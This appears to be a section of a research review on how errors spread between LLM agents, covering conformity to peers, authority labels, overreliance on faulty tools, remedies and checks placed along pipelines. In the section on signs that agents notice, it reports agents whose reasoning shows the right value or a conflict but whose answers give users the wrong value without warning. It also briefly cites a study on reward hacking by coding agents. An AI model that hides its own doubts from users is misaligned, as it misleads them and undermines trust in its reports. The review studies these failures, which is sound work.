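The written reasoning shows that a model often had the evidence it needed to answer correctly. One question asked which director is from the US, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. It also noted that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then chose Wang "for consistency". Another question asked for the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone With the Wind*. Without a message, the model named Laurence Olivier, who was married to the actress Vivien Leigh. After a message naming Rhett Butler, it decided that the question was about the character's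 husband.

Two annotators read 60 such traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6 and found that nearly all cited relevant evidence before following the message. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 usually wrote no reasoning, although they were instructed to. Written reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its answer, so these traces cannot establish whether the receiver gives the message too much weight or stops using the evidence. They show that supplying the evidence, and even having the model quote it, is not enough to keep the model from following a wrong message.

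### Removing the message

If wrong messages do harm, a system could withhold them. Gong and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-4o-mini, using their knowledge of which messages were wrong:

| Benchmark | Upstream answers that were wrong | Effect of removal on those tasks (points) | Effect of removal on all tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | +10.9 | −1.3 |
| LBMusique | 44% | +6.7 | −7.7 |
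| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13% | +1.7 | −21.8 |

Removing every message lowers accuracy on all three benchmarks, because the receiver loses the correct ones too. The cost is highest on 2WikiMultihopQA, where most messages are right. (Only 16 of the upstream answers there were wrong, so the gain of 1.7 points is very uncertain.)

A real system would have to guess which messages are wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged messages on BIRD, 92% of them were wrong, and removing them raised overall accuracy from 40% to 46%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 35% of the flagged messages were wrong, and removing them lowered accuracy slightly. The effect of removing flagged messages therefore depends on the detector's precision and on how much the correct messages were helping.

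On tasks with wrong upstream answers, replacing the receiver with another model added 11 to 24 points beyond the gain from removing the message. Part of this extra gain is probably a selection effect, because GPT-4o-mini had already failed these tasks as the upstream agent, so almost any other model had an advantage over it. Keeping the message and adding a warning is a gentler intervention. A warning that correctly identified the error helped most, a general warning helped less, and one that pointed to a made-up error did not help.

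### Whether wrong peers have more influence than right ones

Related studies of conformity usually show a model what several other agents supposedly answered. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, see the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were split and 51.5% when all six were right. Compared with split peers, unanimous peers raised the rate of abandoning correct answers by 47 percentage points and the rate of correcting wrong ones by only 19.

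The comparison is uneven because the right answer already had the most support in the split condition, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Moving to six wrong peers is therefore a bigger change than moving to six right ones. The questions that a model gets wrong at first are also likely to be harder. The models varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time in both directions.

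*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared the answer each model gave alone with the answer it gave after seeing four peers agree, and found the opposite. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 23 open-weight models abandoned 23% of their correct answers when the peers were wrong, but fixed 59% of their wrong answers when the peers were right. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, the figures were 71% and 95%. It seems unsafe to conclude that models are generally easier to mislead than to correct, because the direction of the difference depends on the baseline, and a model that doesn't know an answer has little basis for rejecting a suggestion.

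Hussain and Nielbo's results do agree with Gong and colleagues on copying. When a unanimous wrong group displaced a model's correct answer, the model switched to the group's answer in 84% to 89% of cases. Even one wrong peer, which is closer to an ordinary handoff, displaced 11% of correct answers on MMLU and 43% on SimpleQA. On MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics, step-by-step reasoning made models better both at keeping correct answers and at accepting corrections. It did not bring both benefits on recall questions, which may partly explain why it helped so unevenly in the handoff experiments.

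Newer models are also susceptible, at least when the suggestion is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, sentences with a missing word. When one other participant supposedly preferred a word that the model sometimes used, the model chose that word 22 percentage points more often. With ten participants, the shift was 49 points. There was almost no shift toward words far in meaning from the model's own choice. Word choice has no wrong answer, so the test does not give an error rate. But it suggests that an agent would accept $66 million in place of $60 million more readily than $6 billion.

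### Authority labels

Developers often give agents roles such as "expert" or "team leader", and some of these labels affect how much influence an answer has. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On a reading test, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to "domain experts" and 16.0% of the time when it was attributed to other language models. With no outside opinion, the models were wrong on 10% to 12% of these questions, so the answers attributed to language models had only a small effect.

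A label on the peers can change how often a model adopts their wrong answer, even when the label is irrelevant to the task. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, mostly on science and logic questions. When the peers had no label, the models adopted their unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 19.6% when the peers were described as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when they were described as not safety-aligned. It was 4.2% when the peers were assigned to an arbitrary colour group other than the model's own.

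Qu and colleagues report that models follow labelled peers more often as their number rises from one to five, whether they are right or wrong. However, the unlabelled peers in that test always gave the opposing answer, so each added label also added a vote for the labelled peers' answer. In a cleaner comparison, a single peer in a split group gained a title, which raised the loss of correct answers from 15.6% to 20.6%.

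Other experiments show that some role titles give an agent more influence than others. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss which of two texts was better. Agents called experts or mentors had more influence than those called judges or managers, provided that they took a clear position. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that naming one agent the "instructor" of a group did not make it dominant.

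These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that the labels "teammate" and "unverified tool" made no difference. Neither label claims expertise, and the receivers in that experiment had an argument and evidence to consider. Most of the studies in which labels mattered supplied only answers, so the models had little besides the label to judge them by.

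## Why agents pass on reports they have reason to doubt

An agent that passes on a wrong report may have seen nothing wrong with it, or it may have written in its reasoning that the report looked wrong and then used it anyway. Better detection would help in the first case but not in the second, where the agent has to act on a doubt it already has. Experiments from September and October 2026 found many examples of both.

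### Three tools with wrong returns

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a delegated language-model agent and a code executor. In each case they took a correct output and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

In the search test, agents answered 418 factual questions using searches they chose themselves, and another model rewrote the results to support a fixed wrong answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, a plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, who had left office, and an unrelated one was "11". The model removed the correct answer from the results and rewrote repeat searches too, so searching again did not help.

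The test with a delegated agent is closest to an ordinary handoff. A user asks an agent for summaries of three papers or novels, and the agent can delegate the reading of each one. The agent gets back five sentences without the source text, and one of the main claims is false. In the false summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind most language models, the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention.

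The researchers used 300 arithmetic problems for the code executor. They scaled every number in its output up or down by a factor of at most two, and for half of the problems they also reversed each number's sign.

The adoption rate is the share of wrong returns whose wrong content reappears in the agent's final answer. The override rate, as before, covers only questions the agent can answer unaided, which here means getting at least two of three attempts right. Suppose an agent receives wrong returns on ten questions, six of which it can answer unaided. If it repeats the wrong answer on seven of the ten, including three of those six, its adoption rate is 70% and its override rate is 50%.

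The averages for plausible errors were as follows:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Delegated agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Less plausible errors still spread, though less often. Agents adopted unrelated search answers, such as "11" for the chancellor, 12.6% of the time. When the code executor's result was off by more than a factor of two, they adopted it 24.5% of the time.

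Agents adopted 56% of wrong code outputs that had the right sign but only 15% of those with the wrong sign. They also adopted fewer wrong sums (13%) than wrong logarithms (57%), presumably because addition is easier to check without a tool. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 5% of the wrong code outputs, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60%. However, Muse adopted 68% of the plausible wrong search answers, so its resistance to wrong code outputs did not carry over to search.

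The highest rates come from a test on long documents, in which an agent answers a multiple-choice question about a text and can request a reading report from a delegated agent. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, seven models adopted the false answer in 94.7% of cases, with an override rate of 91.9%. They answered 99.2% of the questions correctly when the report was correct, so they depended on it almost completely.

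That override rate is less informative than it looks, because some of the answers that the report overrode were probably lucky guesses, which an agent is right to give up. The models got only 40% of these questions right without a report, and a model that guessed at random among the four options would get at least two of three attempts right on 16% of the questions.

Errors from two tools can also combine. In another test, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy fell from about 98% when both tools returned correct results to between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones.

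Most of the 14 models are small or medium-sized, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, and their override rates were 33.3% to 40.0%. Those override rates are better than the 14-model average of 56.4%, but worse than the 21.3% that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, scored on the full set. The margins of error are wide, from 14% to 55% for Sonnet 5, because each model answered each question only once.

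### Whether relying on a tool is a mistake

One objection is that agents are supposed to rely on their tools, and the figures partly support it. Six of the models answered 94% of the questions correctly with correct search results and 53% without searching. Even if they got every question wrong when the results were wrong, they would still do better with search until about 44% of the results were wrong. For the code executor, the same rough calculation gives a threshold of about 14%, because these models solve 86% of the problems on their own. An agent that knows nothing about a tool's record could reasonably follow the tool most of the time.

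The adoption rate doesn't answer this objection well because it includes questions where the agent has no better answer. Agents adopted 77% of the plausible wrong search answers about fast-changing facts, compared with 60% for facts that never change. They adopted 55% of false claims about papers too recent to be in their training data, compared with 24% of those about well-known older papers. Both differences are sensible, since agents use tools largely to get recent information.

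The override rate counts only errors that the agent had some means of avoiding. In the search test, it stayed between 54% and 56% regardless of how fast the facts change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, an answer no recent event could have changed, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

Even so, a high override rate does not prove bad judgment. As with single handoffs, a sensible policy will sometimes lose a correct answer. In this test the search results consistently supported the wrong answer, and a person might well have accepted it too.

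Bad judgment is a better supported explanation with code. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. The models could evidently do much of the arithmetic but did not rely on that ability when they had an executor. Part of the reason may be that the tool version explicitly told them to solve the problem with the tool. Search results and delegated summaries had about as much influence whether or not the user supplied them.

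How much these findings matter depends on how often real tools return wrong information, which the experiments do not measure. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a real case in a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The tools worked correctly, but their printed output left out details such as search limits and caps on the number of results, and an agent gave users wrong or incomplete information. In one test, verifying models accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90 when the output lacked these details, and rejected them 90 times out of 90 when it included them. The verifiers had little reason to doubt the original output, so training them to act on doubts would not have helped much.

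### Signs that agents notice

Agents notice explicit errors much more readily than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into 24 multi-step tasks and tested six models from the Claude (Haiku 4.5 versions), DeepSeek and Qwen families. Agents treated an explicit error, such as a timeout, as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the tool call had succeeded and nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% was probably not real detection. The measure can also undercount detection, because it relies on what agents wrote and misses any that noticed a problem without mentioning it.

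Yang and colleagues also looked in agents' behaviour for signs that the agents had noticed a wrong output. Nearly every model made more calls to the code executor after a wrong output than after a correct one, which suggests, though only indirectly, that the models had detected something. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of coding agents that face faulty tests, scores recognition of the fault from the agent's private reasoning and disclosure from its final answer. It does not count a workaround as recognition.

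A similar comparison is possible in the search and code tests. The table covers only runs in which the agent adopted a plausible wrong return and its final reasoning was readable:

| Model and tool | Runs with readable reasoning | Reasoning mentions a conflict (%) | Reasoning gives the right value (%) | Answer warns the user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 731 of 731 | 49.9 | 17.6 | 0.1 |
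| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 670 of 670 | 59.3 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code | 355 of 355 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code | 173 of 173 | 96.0 | 64.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, search | 418 of 639 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, code | 368 of 439 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, search | 43 of 519 | 62.8 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-30B-Think's results on code are the clearest. It gave the user a wrong number in 355 runs. Its reasoning contained the right number in 259 of those runs, but it never warned the user.

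Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the 25,659 answers that adopted a wrong search or code return, including implausible returns, contained a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse, which gave one in 53% of the search answers where it adopted a wrong return. Excluding Muse, the overall rate was 1.5%. The required format asked only for a final line with the answer, so the models were free to add a warning above it.

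The reasoning figures are hard to compare across models because Qwen's are based on full reasoning text, whereas the OpenAI and Google interfaces give only summaries. A summary that mentions a conflict is reasonable evidence that the conflict came up in the reasoning, but a summary may also omit a conflict that did come up. The gap between Qwen's 96% and GPT-5.4-mini's 4% on code may therefore depend as much on what each company reveals as on how often each model detects a conflict. For the two Gemini models on code, summaries were readable in only 3 of 214 and 5 of 75 adopting runs, which is too few to support any conclusion.

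The label for a conflict is also broad. It includes remarks about rounding or formatting, and a run counts as giving the right value even if the model then dismissed that value. People who labelled a sample of Qwen's search reasoning disagreed with about 16% of the conflicts that the automatic judge had found. The table also leaves out every run in which the agent doubted a return and rejected it, so the 96% is not the share of doubts that Qwen ignored.

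Models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, also differ between correct and wrong code outputs. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of three open-weight models just after the first code output. It separated the wrong outputs that a model went on to accept from the correct ones almost perfectly (at least 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So the activations contain information about the error, but this does not show that the models use it when they answer.

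### What an agent can do with a doubt

An agent that suspects an error may not know the right answer. In the code test, the executor multiplied its output by the same factor every time, so repeating the calculation reproduced the error. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew, or worked out the answer by hand. Even if neither was practical, it could have told the user that the output looked wrong, so the missing warnings seem harder to excuse than the wrong answers.

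*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) examines what happened after data-analysis agents checked a suspect result. It includes 1,572 runs in which later tool returns could be wrong as well as the first. In 101 of these runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer. Every relevant check was corrupted in 78 of the 101, and only one of the other 23 included a check that clearly returned the right answer. Most of these agents had been misled a second time rather than ignoring good evidence.

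When only the first return was wrong, starting again worked well. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89% of 118 tasks right in one attempt, and 100% when the software ran each task twice and kept the second answer. When the second run received the first answer with instructions to verify it, the score was 90%. The automatic scoring may have been unfair to this method, since people who judged 20 of the tasks put both two-run methods at 100%. The instructions added no clear benefit beyond that of a second attempt.

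Making checks compulsory can matter a good deal. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 maths problems in which one tool call returned a wrong result. Sonnet 5 got 81.5% right without a check, and 80% to 85% when it could choose to call a verifier. The agents called the optional verifiers in only 26 of 109 runs. When the software required a review before the final answer, both models got 100% right. The required review led each model to distrust a correct tool result once in 31 runs, but this didn't reduce either model's accuracy.

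This success may not carry over to harder work, because the 31 problems were easy enough to solve without a tool and a repeated call returned the correct value. In Kraishan's longer tasks, telling agents to check briefly after every tool call hardly changed how often they noticed wrong values (59.6% with the instruction, 60.6% without). Agents may overlook a brief reminder more easily than a separate review step, but the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

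Extra reasoning did not close the gap either. Kraishan compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found that the reasoning models noticed problems 9 points less often, changed their next action 10 points more often, and recovered about equally often. The recovery measure is based on the software environment's final state, so it would miss a wrong value that the agent passed on only in its report.

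### Remedies and their costs

Yang and colleagues tested several remedies on six of the models or fewer. The first was to add one of three instructions to the prompt. "Compare" told the agent to compare the return with its prior knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" told it to make a substantially different check if it found a conflict. "Disclose" told it to state any conflict and explain its choice. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy with correct returns and the second is the adoption rate with wrong ones:

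| Tool | No instruction (%) | Compare (%) | Verify (%) | Disclose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Delegated agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

"Verify" looks like the best of the three instructions because it lowers adoption with every tool and barely reduces accuracy. But the gains are modest and vary by model. With delegated summaries, "verify" lowered adoption by 18 points for GPT-OSS-20B and raised it by 7 points for Qwen3-30B. "Compare" lowered accuracy on search almost entirely because of Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. That model also received far fewer wrong returns with this instruction, so it may have been skipping the search and answering from memory.

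The adoption rate is not a fair test of "disclose", because an agent that gives the wrong value as its final answer is counted as adopting it even if the agent explains that the evidence conflicts. A reader would be much better off with that explanation than with the wrong value alone.

Labels on search results helped a little. When the results carried a "low" reliability label and the prompt told agents to consider it, mean adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "high" label it was 74.9%. Labels naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source all gave rates between 71% and 72%. The labels had no reliable effect unless the prompt told agents to consider them. Only wrong results were labeled, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy would fall if correct results were mistakenly labeled "low". Reliability labels also need some basis in a tool's record, which is what methods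 for matching trust to reliability try to supply.

Further training gave weak results:

- Fine-tuning on successful runs made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. Its accuracy with correct returns fell by 9 to 11 points, and its adoption rate rose by 10 to 12. Adding examples that resisted wrong returns did not solve the problem.
- Training on pairs of responses, with a preference for the one that resisted the wrong return, lowered adoption in all three models tested. The reductions were only 1 to 5 points, and accuracy with correct returns fell by up to 1.7 points.
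- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, whether the return was right or wrong, largely preserved accuracy. It lowered adoption by 2.5 points in Qwen3-30B and raised it slightly in the other two models.
- Training Gemma-4-12B to imitate a teacher model cut its accuracy with correct returns from 93% to between 59% and 73%, without lowering adoption.

The fine-tuning set contained 194 successful runs with correct returns, and there were 327 preference pairs. Training at this small scale is weak evidence about what larger efforts could achieve.

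The last remedy was to steer the model's internal activations. The researchers measured the average difference between activations after wrong and correct code outputs, then added a multiple of that difference while the model generated its answer. On 100 new problems, a small multiple lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong returns from 23% to 29%, with no loss when the returns were correct. The same multiple lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption rate from 28% to 25%, but its accuracy with wrong returns fell from 17% to 7%, so it was mostly replacing the tool's wrong answers with other wrong answers. At the largest multiple, Qwen3-30B adopted only 3% of the wrong returns, but its accuracy with correct returns fell from 100% to 10%.

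## How an error changes along a chain and where a check can catch it

An agent that doubts a figure can compare it with the source, if it has the source and the figure is still in the text. After several handoffs, the figure may have become a percentage and then a phrase with no number. These changes can hide an error or remove it.

### From a raw figure to approved text

In the cost example, the upstream agent writes $66 million for this year's costs instead of $60 million. Suppose three more agents follow, each of which sees only the text before it:

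| Stage | Text | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw figure | Costs were $66 million this year | The filing |
| Derived number | Costs rose 32% | The filing and a calculation from two of its figures |
| Narrative | Costs rose by almost a third as the company expanded | The same, plus evidence about the cause |
| Approved text | The same sentence, marked as reviewed | The same, plus a reason to look again |

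At the first stage, a checker only has to compare two numbers. At the second, a search of the filing won't find "32%", but it probably wouldn't find the correct 20% either. A checker that still has last year's figure of $50 million can work back to $66 million. Without that figure it can't, because many pairs of figures give the same percentage. The narrative then gives a cause for the 32% rise, although part of that rise didn't happen.

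Singh and Pawar call these four states raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. They model movement between the states as a Markov process, in which the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current one.

### The data-processing inequality

If each agent in a chain sees only its predecessor's output, no later output can contain more information about the truth than an earlier one. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory.

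In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, X₀ the filing, and X₁ to Xₙ the agents' outputs in order. If each output depends only on the one before it, apart from chance, then

I(Y; X₀) ≥ I(Y; X₁) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; Xₙ).

Here I(Y; X) is the mutual information between Y and X. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y before reading X minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, which is one bit of uncertainty. Each agent in a chain has a 90% chance of passing on the answer it receives and a 10% chance of passing on the opposite one. The first agent's output is right 90% of the time and contains 0.53 bits of information about the answer. The second is right 82% of the time (0.32 bits) and the third 76% of the time (0.20 bits). More reasoning would not help the third agent, because a swapped answer looks the same as a correct one.

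Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to compare an agent that has the full context with one that has only a message made from it. They argue that an agent with the full context could generate the same message and then answer as the message's reader would, so the lowest achievable error rate with the full context cannot be higher than the lowest with only the message.

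The inequality limits what an ideal reader could extract, so a later agent can still give a better answer than an earlier one. If the note has $66 million in its text and $60 million in a table, a careful downstream agent may notice the conflict and use information already in the note to work out which figure is right.

The limit also does not apply when an agent has another way to find the truth. A Writer that can open the filing, or that learned the company's costs in training, does not depend only on the Analyst's text.

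Tran and Kiela point out a further exception, which arises because models often use long contexts poorly. The inequality compares a message with the full context, not with the part that a model actually uses. A good summary can therefore help a model more than a long document that it uses poorly.

Their experiments gave single agents and groups of agents the same budget of reasoning tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models on questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, average accuracy was 39.0% for a single agent and 37.6% for agents working in sequence. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the sequence did better (36.4% against 29.0%). The inequality does not predict how large the difference will be. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of when several agents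 help, similarly states that its theorems apply to language models only as far as their assumptions do.

### The cost of losing sight of the source

The loss can be large. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a four-stage pipeline on maths problems. In one version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output, while in the other it also received the original problem.

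On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% in the first version, without sight of the problem, and 55.5% in the second, with it. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%. The 40.5-point gap between the two versions was the largest in the main comparison, but 17 of the 20 open-weight models tested on that pipeline had a clear gap. The newer Gemma-4-12B solved 45% without sight of the problem and 82% with it.

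The extra length of the input does not explain the gain. On a second set of problems, Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all the words of the problem with blanks but kept its layout, and this produced no gain. The size of the loss depended heavily on what a stage was told to pass on. In a three-stage pipeline, a stage that listed only the quantities and the question lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by 36.5 points. When the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the drop was 7.0 points.

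These losses come from omissions rather than false statements, but the same limit applies to both. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a similar effect in chains where each agent had only its predecessor's note. When a rule took several agents' turns to work out, most agents had observations they could not yet interpret, and their notes left out much of what mattered. The same model wrote far better notes once it could read the full record.

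### An experiment with planted errors

Singh and Pawar tested what happens to false figures in their financial pipeline, where a Researcher collects figures from company filings and passes them to an Analyst, a Writer and a Reviewer. After the Researcher's turn, software planted 346 errors across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Even the smallest planted error in an amount was larger than the 10% error in the cost example.

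In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini acted as all four agents, and two checkers examined the output of each stage. A GPT-4o judge, given no source documents, looked for suspicious claims. A number matcher, which used no language model, compared figures with reference values. Some of these values came from the Researcher's text before the errors were added, a version no real pipeline would have.

| Output checked | Judge detects (%) | Matcher detects (%) | Either detects (%) |
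|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The largest drop comes when the Analyst turns raw figures into derived ones. The Reviewer makes little difference, presumably because it mostly edits.

Singh and Pawar interpret the decline as errors becoming harder to detect. That is probably part of the explanation, but some errors may have disappeared from the text. A short narrative leaves out many figures, and an error that the Writer drops counts as undetected. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, the share of planted numbers still in the text fell from 96.8% after the Researcher to 92.2%, 65.9% and finally 60.7%. Singh and Pawar describe 23.7% of the errors in the first experiment as surviving undetected by either checker, but some of these may have been dropped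 from the text.

A second experiment tested other judges on the Researcher's output, where the errors were easiest to find. The share of errors detected ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Every model caught a larger share of wrong percentages than of wrong dollar amounts, because a plausible dollar amount gives little reason for suspicion. These rates don't show how often the judges would flag correct figures.

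The third experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no check, one had a number-matching check after the Reviewer, and one had the same kind of check at every handoff. When a handoff check found a wrong figure, it marked the figure and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected one.

| Result | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
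|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survive (%) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 16.2 |
| Reports with no surviving error (%) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 68.6 |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Only one of the handoff checks' 266 interventions was a false alarm. In 87 of them, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one. Singh and Pawar think these missing figures explain most of the drop in the quality score, which measures internal consistency but not accuracy.

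### Timing and the power to correct

Singh and Pawar's experiment does not establish their conclusion that the timing of checks in a pipeline matters more than whether there are any. Timing was not the only difference between the checks, because the handoff checks could pass a correction to the next agent, while the end check could only detect an error.

The end check therefore left the report unchanged, so the 2.3-point difference from no check is presumably random variation, as is the 0.28 difference in quality scores between these two versions. This makes the apparent drop in quality from handoff checks rather uncertain. The drop is 0.51 compared with the end check but only 0.23 compared with no check.

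A fair test of timing would let the end check send its corrections back to the Writer. Such a check would probably have plenty to correct, since in the first experiment the matcher still detected 67.1% of the errors in the final text. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that an end check fails because the information needed for verification is gone. The results support letting checks correct errors, but how much of the benefit comes from checking early is still unknown.

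The paper's "escape rates" also make late checks look worse than they were. Singh and Pawar report that 24.6% of errors escape the first check, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third. They calculated these rates by dividing each check's detections by all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. The published confidence interval for the third check's detection rate, 7.5% to 13.9%, fits a sample of 346. It would be about twice as wide if the sample included only the errors still present.

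Dividing by the errors still present gives a gentler decline. The counts in this table come from the paper's percentages, and the last column is a recalculation that does not appear in the paper:

| Check after | Errors present | Errors flagged | Share of all 346 (%) | Share of those present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 335 | 261 | 75.4 | 261 ÷ 335 = 77.9 |
| Analyst | 243 | 179 | 51.7 | 179 ÷ 243 = 73.7 |
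| Writer | 85 | 37 | 10.7 | 37 ÷ 85 = 43.5 |

By this calculation, the first check misses about 22% of the errors that reach it, the second 26% and the third 56%. The second check is nearly as good as the first. The third is clearly worse, but it had only 85 errors to catch, and these were probably harder than average, since two checks had already missed them.

(The recalculation assumes that the checks flagged only errors counted as present. The two counts may use slightly different matching rules, so the shares are approximate.)

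Singh and Pawar multiply their three escape rates to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, but they measured 16.2%. With the recalculated rates, the prediction is even further off, at about 3%. The formula assumes that a flagged error disappears and that each check has an independent chance of catching what remains. But 243 of the 261 errors that the first check flagged were still in the Analyst's text, and the second and third checks together flagged only five errors that the first had missed. The later checks may have helped by repeating a correction that an agent had ignored, but their contribution is unclear because no version of the pipeline had only the first check.

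Counting numbers in the text has weaknesses too. An Analyst that writes "the earlier figure of $66 million is wrong" has handled the error well, but a simple match would count the error as present. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents this kind of mistake in another multi-agent test. The count could also miss an error that is still doing harm, because a report that gives only the 32% rise no longer contains $66 million.

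### Chains in which the error score falls

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that later agents made fewer unsupported claims. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B wrote about ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, in 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The amplification factor, which is the last agent's score divided by the first's, was therefore 0.64, and any value below 1 means attenuation.

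Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, although one might expect it to rise as hallucination declines. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next to see why:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims followed (%) |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2 |
| Preserved it | 21.3 |
| Weakened it | 19.4 |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4 |
| Amplified a false claim | 7.3 |
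| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8 |
| Changed a claim's meaning | 1.6 |

Corrections account for much of the improvement, but an agent can also lower the hallucination score by deleting a doubtful claim or making it vaguer, which removes some true details. A single agent with retrieved documents had a higher hallucination score than the three-agent chain but also higher accuracy, at about 0.80 to 0.82.

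Part of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 is probably due to the order of the models. The published averages are exactly consistent with GPT-5.3 always writing first and Llama-3-70B always writing last. Llama had the lowest hallucination score of the three models, so putting it last would make the chain look better. In a separate comparison of model orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 for GPT-5.3 when it wrote first. Reading other agents' drafts therefore does seem to have helped.

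The chains also differ from the financial pipeline in several ways that could explain the different results:

| | Financial pipeline | Topic chains |
|---|---|---|
| What a later agent sees | Its predecessor's text | The original prompt and all earlier outputs |
| Source of the errors | Planted by software | The models' own mistakes |
| Can the agent correct them from memory? | Seldom, for a particular company's figures | Often, for general knowledge |
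| Measure | Whether a particular wrong number survives | Average score over all claims |

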